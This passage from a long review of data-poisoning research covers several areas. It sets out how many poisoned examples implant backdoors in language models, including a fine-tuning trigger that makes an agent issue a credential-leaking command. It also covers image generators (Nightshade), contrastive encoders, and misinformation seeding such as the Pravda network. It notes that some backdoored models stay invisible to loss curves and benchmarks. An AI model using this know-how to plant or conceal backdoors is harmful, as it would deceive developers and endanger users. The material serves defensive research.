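| 55–65% | 17 of 20 |
| 65–100% | 4 of 4 |

The success rate falls from 46% to 35% between the third and fourth rows, but it rises steadily when the runs are sorted by the number of poisoned examples. This supports the idea that success depends on that number, though the benign data varied only fourfold. No run had more than 3,181 benign examples, so any run with at least 750 poisoned ones had a poison share of at least 19%. Pallakonda and colleagues conclude that a bigger clean dataset doesn't protect against a fixed number of poisoned examples, but their runs can't show whether 1,000 would still work among a million. Every run also went through its data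 twice, so larger datasets meant more training steps, which could have hidden some of the effect of dilution.

Near the threshold, the outcome depended largely on chance. Four runs with the same 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 benign examples, differing only in their random seed, ended with success rates of 23%, 89%, 99.6% and 99.7%. Their final training losses were almost identical, so a developer watching the loss couldn't have told which runs had acquired the backdoor.

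The share of poisoned examples did affect whether the backdoor stayed hidden. Of the 36 successful runs in which poisoned examples didn't outnumber benign ones, 31 produced a model that issued the malicious command on at most 2% of ordinary requests. When poisoned examples were in the majority, only 7 of 27 did. With 795 benign examples, the typical successful model misbehaved on 94% of ordinary requests, so it had learned to issue the command but not to limit it to requests containing the trigger. This would matter little to someone poisoning a web crawl, where clean data are always the majority, but it matters in small fine-tuning sets.

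The number of poisoned examples needed varies widely between experiments. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) studies adapters, which are small sets of added parameters that people train and share in place of a whole model. A reliable backdoor took about 23 poisoned examples in a model with 1.5 billion parameters and at most 15 in one with 7 billion.

| Experiment | Behaviour after the trigger | Poisoned examples needed | Clean data |
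|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, pretraining | Gibberish | More than 100, at most 250 | 6 to 260 billion tokens |
| Souly and colleagues, fine-tuning of GPT-3.5-turbo | Answers in German | 50 to 90 | About 1,000 to 100,000 examples |
| Pallakonda and colleagues, fine-tuning of Qwen3-4B | An extra command that leaks credentials | At least 750, commonly 1,000 or more | 795 to 3,181 examples |

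The more complicated behaviour took roughly ten times as many examples as the change of language. The added complexity probably explains part of the gap, but the models, training settings and definitions of success also differ, and the learning rate alone changed the number needed more than fourfold on GPT-3.5-turbo. The figure of 250 comes from one behaviour and one training setup, so defenders shouldn't treat it as a general safety limit.

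### What feature learning adds

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, give a mathematical account of why small poison shares can work. They study a very small classifier that separates two clouds of points. The attacker takes a fraction π of one cloud, moves those points some distance in a fixed direction, and gives them the other cloud's label. This shift is the trigger, and A is its size relative to the normal spread of clean points in the same direction. A larger A makes the trigger easier for the model to learn, but also easier for people to notice.

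Suppose first that the classifier is linear, meaning that it adds up its inputs with fixed weights. When π is small, training gives the trigger direction a weight proportional to πA. A test point that carries the trigger lies a distance A further along that direction, so its score changes by an amount proportional to

πA × A = πA².

To keep the attack equally successful as π shrinks, the attacker has to keep πA² constant, so A must grow as π^(−1/2).

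Neural networks can also learn features, which means that training changes the patterns they respond to as well as the weights on them. Seddik and Seddik represent this by adding the square of one feature and pointing that feature in the direction of the trigger. Training now gives the squared term a weight proportional to πA². A triggered point has a squared displacement of A², so the change in its score is proportional to

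πA² × A² = πA⁴,

and A only has to grow as π^(−1/4). With 100 times less poison, the attacker needs a trigger 10 times stronger against the linear classifier, but only about 3.2 times stronger against the one that learns features. In both cases the accuracy on clean points changes only by an amount proportional to π², which is tiny when π is small.

Simulations agreed with both exponents for π between 1% and 36%. Some used random samples from bell-shaped distributions with the same averages and correlations as standard image collections, not the images themselves. Seddik and Seddik also trained neural networks with fixed and with adaptable features, and the adaptable ones needed a weaker trigger at every poison share. The theory assumes that the feature already points at the trigger. When they let a model learn the direction, its match with the trigger was between 64% and 95% of the maximum.

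Seddik and Seddik's formulas don't by themselves explain the near-constant count in language models, although they present their result as a mechanism for it. If the trigger's strength is fixed, πA⁴ stays constant only if π does, so the attacker has to add poison as the clean data grow. Holding the count at 250 while the corpus grows from 12 to 260 billion tokens would cut the share by a factor of 22. According to the theory, the trigger would then have to be about 2.2 times stronger, but Souly and colleagues used the same trigger throughout. The theory also describes a classifier trained on unlimited data, so it depends on the share of poisoned examples and not their number. It models supervised learning with an attacker who changes labels, and π is a share of one class instead of the whole dataset.

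The theory explains how learning features makes a shrinking share less of an obstacle. It may also suggest what is missing from that explanation. A is measured against the spread of clean data in the trigger's direction, and that spread is practically zero for a string that never occurs in clean text. On that reading, A would be enormous at any share. But the proofs require some spread in every direction, so they don't cover this case.

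### How far the pretraining result extends

The largest model in the pretraining experiments had 13 billion parameters, and no model was trained on more than about 40 tokens per parameter. The results don't show what happens in much larger models or in small ones trained for much longer.

Both behaviours tested in pretraining were simple and visible as soon as the model wrote text. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours require more poisoned examples. The fine-tuning results in *SilentCall* suggest that they may, and one of the two kinds of poison in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) had fairly weak effects on agents after post-training.

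The main runs also placed the poison at random throughout the corpus. Someone who publishes all their pages at once cannot control when a training run will reach them, and the fine-tuning experiments show that an attack's success can depend on the order of the training data. An outsider would also need to write more than 250 documents, because those in the experiments were certain to be in the training set.

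Finally, no clean data counteracted the triggers. Most were strings with no ordinary use. The trigger in *SilentCall* was an ordinary date, but every benign example contained a year before 2026.

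## How does clean data on the same subject change what the attacker needs?

The backdoor experiments that needed only a fixed count used triggers that no clean text contradicted. Most subjects already have clean data about them, and the more there is, the more the attacker has to write. A simple counting model shows why. Suppose a model sees the same context k times followed by the attacker's continuation and m times followed by something else, and learns these frequencies exactly. It then gives the attacker's continuation a probability of

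k / (k + m).

With 250 poisoned examples and no clean ones on the subject (k = 250, m = 0), the probability is 1, whether the corpus holds a million documents or a billion. With 25,000 clean examples, it is about 1%. If the corpus and the clean examples on the subject both grow twentyfold, m rises to 500,000 and the probability with 250 poisoned examples falls to 0.05%. The attacker then needs 5,000 poisoned examples to get back to about 1%.

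More generally, reaching a probability s takes

k = m × s / (1 − s)

poisoned examples. Someone who invents a trigger needs a count, because m stays at zero. Someone who wants to change what a model writes about a famous company needs a share, but only of the text about that company. If the company appears in 0.001% of a corpus, matching the clean text one for one takes about 0.001% of the corpus.

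This is an illustration, and neural networks depart from it in several ways. When m is zero, the formula makes one poisoned example enough, yet 100 documents failed in Souly and colleagues' pretraining runs. A slightly more realistic version is

k ≈ k₀ + cm,

where k₀ is the number of examples the model needs to learn the behaviour without opposition, and c is the extra number needed for each competing clean example. Both vary with the model, the behaviour and the quality of the poison, and nobody has fitted this formula across different kinds of model.

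A neural network generalises across related subjects rather than learning each one separately, so clean pictures of puppies may protect the word "dog", and poison aimed at "dog" may damage "puppy". The order of the data also matters, because networks partly forget poison if they then train on a lot of clean data. A hundred copies of one page may not have the same effect as a hundred different pages.

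### Rare signals and coordinated groups

*Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) derives a similar relationship for users who coordinate the data they give to a platform. For instance, freelancers might all add the same unusual formatting to their résumés so that a classifier learns to associate it with a valuable skill. The paper treats such groups as legitimate users pursuing their own interests, but the same mathematics applies to an attacker.

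Let ε be the group's share of the data, and let success S be the probability that the classifier gives the group's chosen label to a random person's data once the signal is added. If members can change both their data and the labels, then

S ≥ 1 − [(1 − ε) / ε] × Δ × ξ − δ / (1 − δ).

Here ξ is the fraction of clean data that already carries the signal. Among clean examples with the signal, Δ is the largest gap between the probability of the most likely label and the probability of the group's label. Δ is zero if the group's label is already the most likely one, and it can't exceed 1. The last term allows for an imperfect classifier, with δ = 0 for the best possible one.

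The connection with the counting model becomes clear after a small rearrangement. The clean examples that carry the signal number m and the group's examples number k, so (1 − ε)ξ/ε is just m/k. For the best possible classifier, the bound becomes

S ≥ 1 − Δ × m/k.

With Δ = 1, guaranteeing 90% success takes ten group examples for every competing clean one, compared with nine in the counting model. If the clean examples are almost evenly split between labels, so that Δ is 0.05, one group example for every two clean ones is enough.

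The same rule can be written as a share of the data. If one clean example in 10,000 carries the signal and Δ = 1, a group with 0.1% of the data is guaranteed 90% success. If one in 100 carries it, the group needs 9.1% for the same guarantee. These sizes are sufficient, so a smaller group may also succeed. The theorem assumes that the classifier knows the full distribution of the data, so it sets no minimum count, and when ξ is zero, a group of any size succeeds.

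Hardt and colleagues tested the theory on almost 30,000 résumés from a freelancing platform, using a language model that tagged each one with up to ten skills. Across more than 2,000 training runs, groups that could change both résumés and labels succeeded almost every time with fewer than 100 résumés. Groups that could change only the résumés needed a few hundred. Someone who writes web text has the same advantage as the groups that could change both.

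The position of the signal in the résumé hardly mattered as long as the token was unique in the dataset. The researchers also randomised some of the clean labels, which weakened the associations competing with the signal without changing the number of résumés, and the threshold for success fell. How strongly clean data resists an attack therefore depends on how well the examples agree with one another as well as how many there are.

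Making a classifier ignore a feature it would otherwise learn is harder. For example, a group might want a video's length to have no effect on its ranking. The share of the data that guarantees success depends on how much the feature reveals about the label throughout the clean data. If removing the feature changes the label probabilities by an average of one percentage point, the bound guarantees 90% success only when the group controls nearly 17% of the data.

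Hardt and colleagues also analysed learners that minimise an average loss with a single lowest point. Their result is useful because it allows examples to differ in influence. Let G be the average pull of the group's examples towards the model it wants, and g the pull of an average competing clean example in the opposite direction. If the rest of the clean data exert no net pull, the group can balance the competition when

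kG ≥ mg.

A poisoned example that has fifty times the influence of a clean one can offset fifty clean examples. Large neural networks don't have such a simple loss, but differences in influence still matter.

Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, studied a music recommender that learns without labels which songs tend to follow which in users' playlists. A group of fans tried to promote a newly released song by adding it to playlists they already owned. As few as 60 playlists produced up to 25 times as many recommendations as expected from the song's frequency in the training data. According to *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), a thesis that reprints the paper, groups with less than 0.01% of the data got their song up to 40 times as many recommendations as songs that appeared about equally often.

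A new song has no clean history, but it still competes with every other song that could come next. In the counting model, the same number of placements has more effect after a song with few recorded successors than after a hit that thousands of other songs have followed. This would explain how careful placement can work better than frequency alone. A large multiple can still mean a low frequency, since 25 times 0.001% is only 0.025%. The fans raised the visibility of an obscure song, and recommendations for other songs stayed largely the same.

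Opposition can come from other organised groups as well as from ordinary users. If two groups attach different outcomes to the same signal, each adds to the other's m. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025) finds that the results depend on the groups' sizes and how closely their aims agree.

### Few pictures for each concept

Image generators train on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures, but only a small fraction show any one thing. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) found that in LAION-Aesthetic, an open dataset of 600 million image-caption pairs, more than 92% of the nouns in the captions each appeared with fewer than 0.04% of the images, or 240,000 pictures. The researchers used this sparsity to make models draw the wrong thing for an ordinary word, such as a cat for "dog", with no trigger.

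Their simplest attack used pictures with false captions. A model trained from scratch on a million pairs had on average 2,260 clean examples related to each target concept. Adding 500 poisoned pairs made 77% of its pictures wrong according to an automatic classifier, and adding 1,000 made 92% wrong. The counting model would give about 18% and 31%. The comparison is inexact because the researchers counted a picture as wrong if it no longer showed the requested concept, even if it didn't show the attacker's choice either. The gap is still large enough to suggest that a poisoned pair had more influence than a clean one.

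The full Nightshade attack increased that influence further. It used pictures that looked natural but were altered so that a model would process them as a different concept, and the researchers chose pictures and captions that all taught the same false association. Clean pictures of dogs vary in breed, pose and background, so their effects on the model are less consistent. Fifty Nightshade images were enough for a success rate of 70% to 80%, and 200 were enough for more than 84%.

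Shan and colleagues then varied the amount of clean data on the target concept. The poison needed for 90% success grew linearly with it and averaged 2% of the related clean data, or one poisoned image for every fifty clean ones. The counting model would require nine poisoned images for every clean one. It therefore understates the influence of each poisoned image by a factor of about 450, though it correctly predicts that the requirement grows in proportion to m.

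Applying the 2% figure to LAION-Aesthetic shows how much the requirement could differ between concepts in a single dataset:

| Concept | Share of dataset on the concept or related ones | Clean pairs | Poisoned pairs at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 0.012% | 72,000 | 1,440 |
| Dragon | 0.104% | 624,000 | About 12,500 |
| Night | 1.69% | 10.1 million | About 203,000 |
| Portrait | 3.28% | 19.7 million | About 394,000 |

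These numbers are extrapolations. The experiment behind the 2% figure used a model trained on about a million pairs, and nobody has shown that the same trend holds at 600 million.

They are also much higher than the roughly 100 images Nightshade became known for. The lower figure holds for the large commercial-scale models in the study because the researchers didn't train them from scratch. They took models already trained on an average of 986,000 clean examples per concept and updated them on 100,000 new pairs plus the poison. If the new pairs had the same mix of subjects as the original data, only about 160 would have concerned any one concept. The simple attack reached 85% success with 750 poisoned examples, several times that number. When a developer updates a model, the competing data in the update can matter more than all the model's earlier training data.

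Clean data that arrives later reduces the effect, but slowly. After 500 images had successfully poisoned a model, the attack still succeeded 84% of the time once the model had trained on another 200,000 clean pairs covering all subjects.

The definition of m also has to include related concepts. The word "sculpture" appeared with 0.032% of the images, but sculpture and its close relatives together accounted for 0.98%, about thirty times as much. In tests on 15 objects, this broader measure predicted the success of the simple attack better than the word's frequency alone did. Poison also affects related concepts. With 100 poisoned images, the attack succeeded on 85% of pictures of the target, 76% of those of its nearest neighbours, and 5% of those of distant concepts, which is within the normal error rate of a clean model.

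Damaging the whole model took far more poisoned images. The attack used 100 for each of 250 concepts, so 25,000 of the 125,000 images in the update, or 20%, were poisoned. A measure of how well pictures matched their captions fell from 0.33 to 0.24, where a generator of random noise scores 0.20. An attacker needs a share of the data on one concept to attack that concept, but again needs a substantial share of all the data to lower quality on everything, as with learners that average their data.

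All of these counts are for altered pictures that reach the model intact. Shan and colleagues released Nightshade as a free tool for artists who want to discourage developers from using their work without permission. *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system designed to undo that protection. The system learns from public examples how the pictures are altered, then detects and removes the alterations in new pictures. The University of Cambridge, where Foerster works, reports that it detects Nightshade images with 99.98% accuracy.

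If a developer cleans every picture this way, publishing more Nightshade images adds almost nothing to k, because a cleaned picture of a dog becomes a clean example again. Shan and colleagues had tested several earlier filters, one of which caught 89% of the falsely captioned pairs but only 47% of the Nightshade images. LightShed does much better because it targets a known tool, so its detection rate is weak evidence of how well it would detect alterations from a tool whose output its developers have never seen.

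### Medical facts with millions of clean mentions

Medicine is a harder case for the attacker because much ordinary text already covers it. In a 2025 *Nature Medicine* paper, Alber and colleagues studied medical misinformation using The Pile, an open text collection that developers often use to train language models. They chose 20 topics each from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. The Pile contained more than 14 million references to these 60 topics, according to TechSpot, in about 4.5% of its documents.

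The researchers replaced or corrupted as little as 0.001% of the training data with misinformation. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review, reports a resulting 4.8% increase in harmful completions. Scores on standard language benchmarks didn't change, so a developer who relied on them would have missed the damage.

The corpus-wide share hides how much clean text the poison had to compete with. Sixty topics in 4.5% of documents means that the average topic appears in at least 0.075% of them. If all the misinformation concerned one average topic, 0.001% of the corpus would come to at most about 1.3% of the material on that topic. Spread over all 60, it would be only about 0.02%. (This treats shares of text and shares of documents as interchangeable, which is only roughly true.)

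At 1.3%, the counting model predicts a small shift in what the language model writes, and the experiment found one. This gives no reason to expect that the same amount of poison would make a model state the false claim every time. At 0.001%, an attacker can succeed in creating a reliable backdoor or in slightly increasing bad medical advice, but these are very different results.

Some of the clean text is also in places that outsiders can change. AMPLYFI (2025), a market-intelligence company, reports that 27.4% of the medical concepts in The Pile were in subsets open to this kind of poisoning. The percentage presumably refers to mentions, since 27.4% of 60 concepts isn't a whole number, which would mean that about 3.8 million of the 14 million mentions came from vulnerable sources. This second-hand figure from a vendor measures only exposure. An attacker would still have to get false text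 into those sources and keep it there until someone collected it.

### Subjects with few reliable sources

At the opposite extreme, reliable sources have published almost nothing on some subjects, which researchers call data voids. These voids are central to a dispute about Pravda, a network of about 150 websites that publish pro-Kremlin material. The network produced 3.6 million articles in 2024, yet DW reports that some of its pages attract only about 1,000 visitors a month. This low traffic led analysts to suspect that its real audience is AI systems.

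Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, reported an audit by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. Ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from the Pravda network 33% of the time. According to UNITED24 Media, the auditors tested 15 claims with neutral, leading and malicious prompts, which produced 450 responses. Of these, 56 linked directly to Pravda articles that spread the claims.

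Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, obtained a much lower figure. They put 13 prompts to four chatbots, repeating each prompt four times in each of two countries. Only 21 of the 416 responses (5%) supported a false claim. Links to Pravda sites appeared in 34 responses (8%), and only four of those used the links to support disinformation.

The two audits covered different chatbots and prompts, so the gap between 33% and 5% doesn't measure a change over time. Alyukov and colleagues also criticise the NewsGuard audit for not publishing its full prompts and coding rules, for using obscure prompts designed to evade safety filters, and for counting some answers that identified a claim as disinformation. Their own sample is small. One chatbot they tested, Gemini 2.5 Flash, supported false claims in 13.5% of its responses.

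Of the 34 links, 14 came from five prompts taken from NewsGuard, 20 came from five prompts about very specific stories that mainstream outlets hadn't covered, and none came from the three prompts about widely debunked claims. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that the chatbots cited Pravda because they found little else, and that there is little evidence of successful "grooming", meaning the deliberate seeding of the web to influence language models. They argue that if grooming had worked, links should have appeared across all types of prompt.

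The counting model doesn't support that last step. A campaign that floods the web with text on every subject would still have the most effect where m is small, so an attack that succeeds only on obscure subjects could still be deliberate. Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could target data voids, but consider it unlikely here because Pravda mostly republishes existing material, whether or not Western media have covered it. That is evidence about Pravda's strategy, but data voids would still be useful to an attacker who looked for them.

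Neither audit separates the effects of training from those of live retrieval. Sadeghi and Blachez say the network infiltrates "retrieved data" and floods both search results and web crawlers, which are different routes into an answer. Alyukov and colleagues tested chatbots connected to search engines through their ordinary web interfaces. Neither audit, of 450 and 416 responses respectively, included a comparison with search turned off. A link to a Pravda article suggests that the chatbot found it while answering, but an answer without a link could reflect either route.

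The claims could plausibly have entered training data through Wikipedia. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found that Wikipedia contributors had regularly cited Pravda sites, and developers commonly train on Wikipedia. It is not known whether any model learned the claims this way. Asking the same models the same questions with search turned off would help settle this, especially for claims that first appeared after some of the models had finished training.

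## What must the attacker be able to write, and what must they know?

The effect of a given number of poisoned examples can depend heavily on which parts of each example the attacker can write. Image encoders are a good example, because researchers have attacked them both with and without control of the captions. An encoder is a network that turns an input into an embedding. Developers train it once on a large unlabelled collection and then build classifiers on top of it, so poison in the encoder can affect tasks the attacker never sees.

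### Captions that work like labels

CLIP, a contrastive model that OpenAI released in 2021, learned from 400 million image-caption pairs. It has one encoder for pictures and another for text. To classify a new picture, the user writes a caption for each possible class, such as "a photo of a basketball", and the model picks the caption whose encoding is closest to the picture's. The training data have no labels, but a false caption has much the same effect as a false label because a caption represents each class.

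Carlini and Terzis tested this on models trained on 3 million captioned pictures. With three poisoned pairs, 40% of the models assigned one chosen picture to the attacker's class, out of 1,000 classes. In a dataset of 15 million, 15 poisoned pairs succeeded 20% of the time. A backdoor required more poisoned pairs, because the model had to associate a small patch with the target class whatever else the picture showed. With 300 poisoned pairs, or 0.01% of the data, the backdoor succeeded about half the time. Earlier backdoor attacks on supervised classifiers needed to poison about 1% of the data on average when the attacker couldn't change the labels.

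Carlini and Terzis used many different captions for the target class so that the model would move the picture's embedding rather than the caption's. Moving the embedding of one picture is a simpler way to fit the poison than moving the embeddings of all those captions.

Carlini and Terzis found that the number of poisoned examples needed stayed nearly constant as the dataset grew, four years before Souly and colleagues found the same in language models. A backdoor with 300 poisoned pairs worked equally well in datasets of 50,000 and 3 million, although the pairs' share of the data fell from 0.6% to 0.01%. With 75 pairs, the backdoor worked in datasets of up to a million but weakened at two and three million, so dilution mattered when the count was low. Larger models were easier to backdoor. The attack never worked on a model with 1 million parameters, worked sometimes at 5 million and worked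 every time at 30 million.

These counts aren't directly comparable with those for language models. Carlini and Terzis trained for 30 passes through the data, so their model processed each of the 300 poisoned pairs 30 times, or 9,000 exposures in total. A language model trained on its corpus once would process each of 250 poisoned documents only once.

Later work, such as the defence in *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment* (2025), still assumes that the attacker can add pairs but can't touch the training process. Some attackers can change only the pictures. *CleanCLIP* (2023), another defence, includes a test in which the attacker marks 1,500 pictures whose captions already mention bananas and leaves the captions alone. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) considers poisoning pictures generally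 more practical than poisoning text in web-scale datasets. Control of the pictures may even be enough to create a false pair, because someone who can replace the pictures behind a dataset's links can choose links whose existing captions suit the attack.

### Pictures without captions

If the data contains only images, the attacker can't use captions and must rely on how the training method pairs images. The method usually pairs two random crops of the same picture, often with altered colours or blurring. If a picture shows a dog and a coloured patch, one crop may contain the dog and the other the patch. The encoder then learns to give the patch and dogs similar representations.

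Early attacks pasted a trigger patch onto pictures of the target class. *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment* explains why this often fails. When the attacker later adds the patch to a picture of a panda, the encoder still responds to the panda, and that response can outweigh its response to the patch. To work reliably, the attack must also train the encoder to ignore the rest of the picture when the patch is present.

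A little geometry makes this precise. Let u be the embedding of a target-class picture, scaled to length 1, and let v be the embedding of the panda with the patch. Split v into a part of length α that points along u and a remainder r at right angles to it. The similarity between the two is

α / √(α² + |r|²).

If α is 1 and the remainder has length 2, the similarity is 0.45. Either doubling α or halving the remainder raises it to 0.71. The older attacks mainly increased α, while noisy alignment also shrinks the remainder, which contains the panda.

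The attack uses composite pictures that show an image of the target class next to an unrelated image with the trigger. When one random crop falls on each part, the training method treats the two crops as views of the same thing. Suppose that a crop has a 20% chance of falling usefully on each part. Two independent crops then cover both parts 2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 8% of the time. Over the 300 training passes in the main experiments, each composite would supply about 24 useful pairs.

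The attacker can't see the model or its settings, but needs ordinary pictures for these composites as well as pictures of the target class. On ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, the limit of 0.5% poison came to about 650 pictures, which is about half the number of clean pictures they compete with in the target class.

The team compared the attack with the older trigger-pasting method and with one in which the attacker controls which pairs the model sees during training. All three left accuracy on ordinary pictures roughly unchanged. The percentages are attack success rates on ImageNet-100 under four contrastive training methods.

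| Training method | Trigger pasted on target class | Noisy alignment | Attacker controls training pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2 | 50.9% | 84.8% | 97.3% |
| BYOL | 70.2% | 71.4% | 98.5% |
| SimSiam | 51.2% | 97.1% | 96.1% |
| SimCLR | 33.9% | 64.8% | 97.7% |

Attackers who controlled training had a high success rate whichever method the developer used. Without that control, success depended heavily on the developer's choice of method, which the attacker couldn't see. With the same amount of poison, the noisy alignment attack succeeded 97% of the time against one method and 65% against another.

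There is also direct evidence that the attack works because of cropping. When the researchers made every crop cover at least 80% of the picture, so that two crops could rarely show separate parts, the attack's success rate fell from 82.3% to 0.5%. However, this defence also sharply reduced accuracy on clean pictures, from 66.1% to 42.9%.

Captions make such careful arrangement largely unnecessary. When the team used the older kind of poison on a CLIP model trained on 50,000 image-caption pairs, the attack succeeded 99.9% of the time, compared with 34% to 70% on images alone. The comparison is rough because the datasets and models differ.

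### Triggers that move pictures between clusters

A deep clustering model sorts pictures into groups during training, so an attacker can disrupt the groups directly rather than through a later classifier. The method that Zhou and colleagues attacked trains on two objectives. The first gives two views of a picture similar embeddings, so the model learns any mark they share. The second makes the model assign both views to the same cluster. By then, pictures with the same mark already have similar embeddings, so this step tends to cluster them together.

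The researchers gave each class its own mark during training and then tested pictures with a mark that belonged to another class. Marks did almost nothing to a model trained on clean data. In poisoned models, clustering accuracy on marked pictures fell as the poison share rose:

| Poison share | ImageNet-10 | ImageNet-Dogs | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0% | 36.5% | 74.5% |
| 5% | 86.8% | 16.7% | 9.3% |
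| 10% | 73.3% | 10.1% | 10.4% |
| 20% | 58.4% | 7.2% | 8.4% |

ImageNet-10 and STL-10 each have ten classes of everyday objects and animals, but 5% poison had little effect on ImageNet-10 and a severe effect on STL-10. The share an attacker needs can thus vary widely between datasets of similar size. Accuracy on unmarked pictures mostly stayed near its original level, but it fell to 25.1% on ImageNet-Dogs at 10% poison.

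The shares are at least ten times larger than in the encoder experiments, and the attacker also has more access, because they replace existing pictures instead of adding new ones. Under the threat model, the attacker has no labels, but the experiments used class labels to decide which pictures got which mark. An attacker without labels could sort everyday objects by eye, but would need some expertise to sort dog breeds.

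Zhou and colleagues describe a white-box attacker and a black-box attacker who develops the poison on a substitute model. They don't compare the two experimentally, so the paper doesn't show how much the white-box attacker's extra knowledge helps.

The closest evidence is a test that repeated the same poisoning on three other clustering models, with 10% poison on ImageNet-10. Accuracy on marked pictures fell to 28.8%, 65.6% and 70.9%, compared with 73.3% for the original model. The marks were enlarged patterns of random colours, which an attacker can make without access to any model's internals. An attacker apparently wouldn't need detailed knowledge of the model, but couldn't have predicted whether the damage would be moderate or nearly total.

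### Altering every picture

Some attacks aim to make an encoder useless for every task. *Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks on Unsupervised Contrastive Learning* does this by adding faint noise to all the training pictures. Each colour value may change by at most 8 steps on a scale of 0 to 255, which people can hardly see. If δ(x) is the noise added to picture x, f is the encoder and L is the contrastive loss, the attacker looks for the encoder and noise that together give

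min L(f; x + δ(x)).

The attacker minimises the loss, just as the developer does. The noise still harms the model because it makes the training task too easy. The encoder can match two views of a picture by their noise without learning what the picture shows.

When every picture was altered, the accuracy of a classifier built on a SimCLR encoder fell from 91.8% to 44.9% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Random noise of the same strength reduced it only to 90.4%. An encoder trained on the altered pictures also did worse on clean data from other collections, such as STL-10, where it scored 43.1%, compared with 78.2% without the attack.

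An owner is well placed to have this access, because they hold the clean originals needed to compute the noise and can alter every picture before releasing any. *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021) suggests, for instance, that social media companies could alter their users' pictures this way to protect them from scraping. An outsider who adds pictures to a web crawl leaves everyone else's pictures clean, and the encoder still has to learn real features to match those. An owner whose pictures make up a small part of a larger crawl has the same problem. The method therefore works best when a scraper uses the owner's collection alone or nearly alone.

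Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors*, assumed that the encoder was clean and instead attacked the labelled data used to train a classifier on top of it. The attacker knew the training data, the encoder's parameters and the training procedure. Adding poison equal to 3% of the clean data reduced accuracy by 29.5% when the classifier was trained on the same pictures as the encoder, and by 39.4% when it was trained on a new dataset.

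Those poisoned pictures looked like meaningless noise. When the researchers required them to resemble ordinary pictures, the same attack reduced accuracy by only 2.5% and 4.4%. Classifiers on a fixed encoder were also "surprisingly robust" to an established method that makes small changes to every training picture. In this setting, full control over the content of a few pictures seems to help an attacker more than small changes to all of them. But a developer who filters out obviously abnormal pictures removes most of that control.

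### When only the unlabelled part is open

Semi-supervised learners typically train on their few labelled examples first, predict labels for the rest, and then train on their high-confidence predictions. An attacker who can write only to the unlabelled data must therefore get the model to predict the wrong label, whereas one who can write to the labelled data can simply mislabel a picture.

Carlini's *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning* describes an attack that adds unlabelled pictures that change gradually from an example of the desired class into the picture the attacker wants mislabelled. The model labels the first few correctly, and because it is trained to give similar pictures the same label, it extends that label step by step to the target. Checking every labelled example wouldn't stop this attack, since their labels can all be correct.

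The attack needs to poison about 0.1% of the data. Carlini and Terzis point out that this is a thousand times the share they needed to make a model misclassify one chosen picture using false captions. The difference in the number of poisoned examples can be much smaller, because 0.1% of a 50,000-picture dataset is 50 pictures, while they used three picture-caption pairs in 3 million. Some of the extra poison is needed because a false caption links the target to the class directly, while unlabelled pictures have to link them through a series of intermediate steps.

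### When the setup changes

An attack can fail because of an ordinary training choice. *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment* also reports tests of an older attack, CTRL, which hides its trigger in fine patterns invisible to people. On CIFAR-10, CTRL succeeded 11% to 22% of the time when training included slight blurring, which is common practice, and 40% to 81% of the time without it. The tests poisoned about 2,500 of the 50,000 pictures, which is 5%, although the paper gives the share as 0.5%. Even at 5%, the attack's success depended on whether training included blurring, which an outsider would have to guess.

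An attacker using noisy alignment needs suitable pictures of the target class. In the main experiments, these came from the same collection as the encoder's training data. When the pictures and the later task came from either of two other collections, the success rate fell to between 43% and 59%. An attacker who guesses wrongly what the encoder will be used for could therefore succeed much less often.

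Poison made for one kind of learner can also fail against another. *Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks on Unsupervised Contrastive Learning* found that earlier poisons, which had made supervised training useless, left contrastive training largely unharmed. Their noise followed the class labels, which contrastive learners never see. A developer could therefore avoid most of the harm by training an encoder on the poisoned pictures without labels, then using the labels only for a simple final classifier. Noise made to attack contrastive learning also worked on supervised models, but noise made with SimCLR didn't transfer well to other contrastive methods.

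The attacker's best choice can depend on how much of the poison ends up in the training data. Carlini and Terzis found that with 75 poisoned pictures, a patch that was always in the same corner worked, while a patch in random positions had almost no effect. Above about 300 pictures, random positions worked much better. An attacker who publishes 1,000 pictures has to choose an approach without knowing how many the developer will collect. The attacker also can't control how developers use the encoder. Some backdoors worked when the model classified pictures by comparing them with captions but failed when a developer trained a new classifier on the embeddings.

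A high success rate doesn't always show that the poisoning worked. In the noisy alignment comparison, the BLTO attack succeeded about 99% of the time on CIFAR-10, but its trigger looked so much like the target class that it also fooled clean models 80% to 90% of the time. Adjusting for this lowered its success rate to between 9% and 18%.

### Who moves last

Attackers usually have to publish their poison before the developer decides how to train. Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) studied the consequences in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*. Their "attackers" are people who slightly alter their photographs before posting them, so that facial recognition systems trained on those photographs won't recognise them later. These systems learn from photographs labelled by identity, but people who poison unlabelled data face the same timing problem.

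The study describes a game played in rounds. In each one, users post altered pictures, and the trainer may use everything collected so far. Users can switch to a better method for new pictures but can't change the ones the trainer already has. If the trainer finds a technique that resists all the alterations used up to a certain date, it can train on pictures from before that date and ignore the rest. This works for faces because they change slowly enough that a picture of someone at 20 can still identify them at 30.

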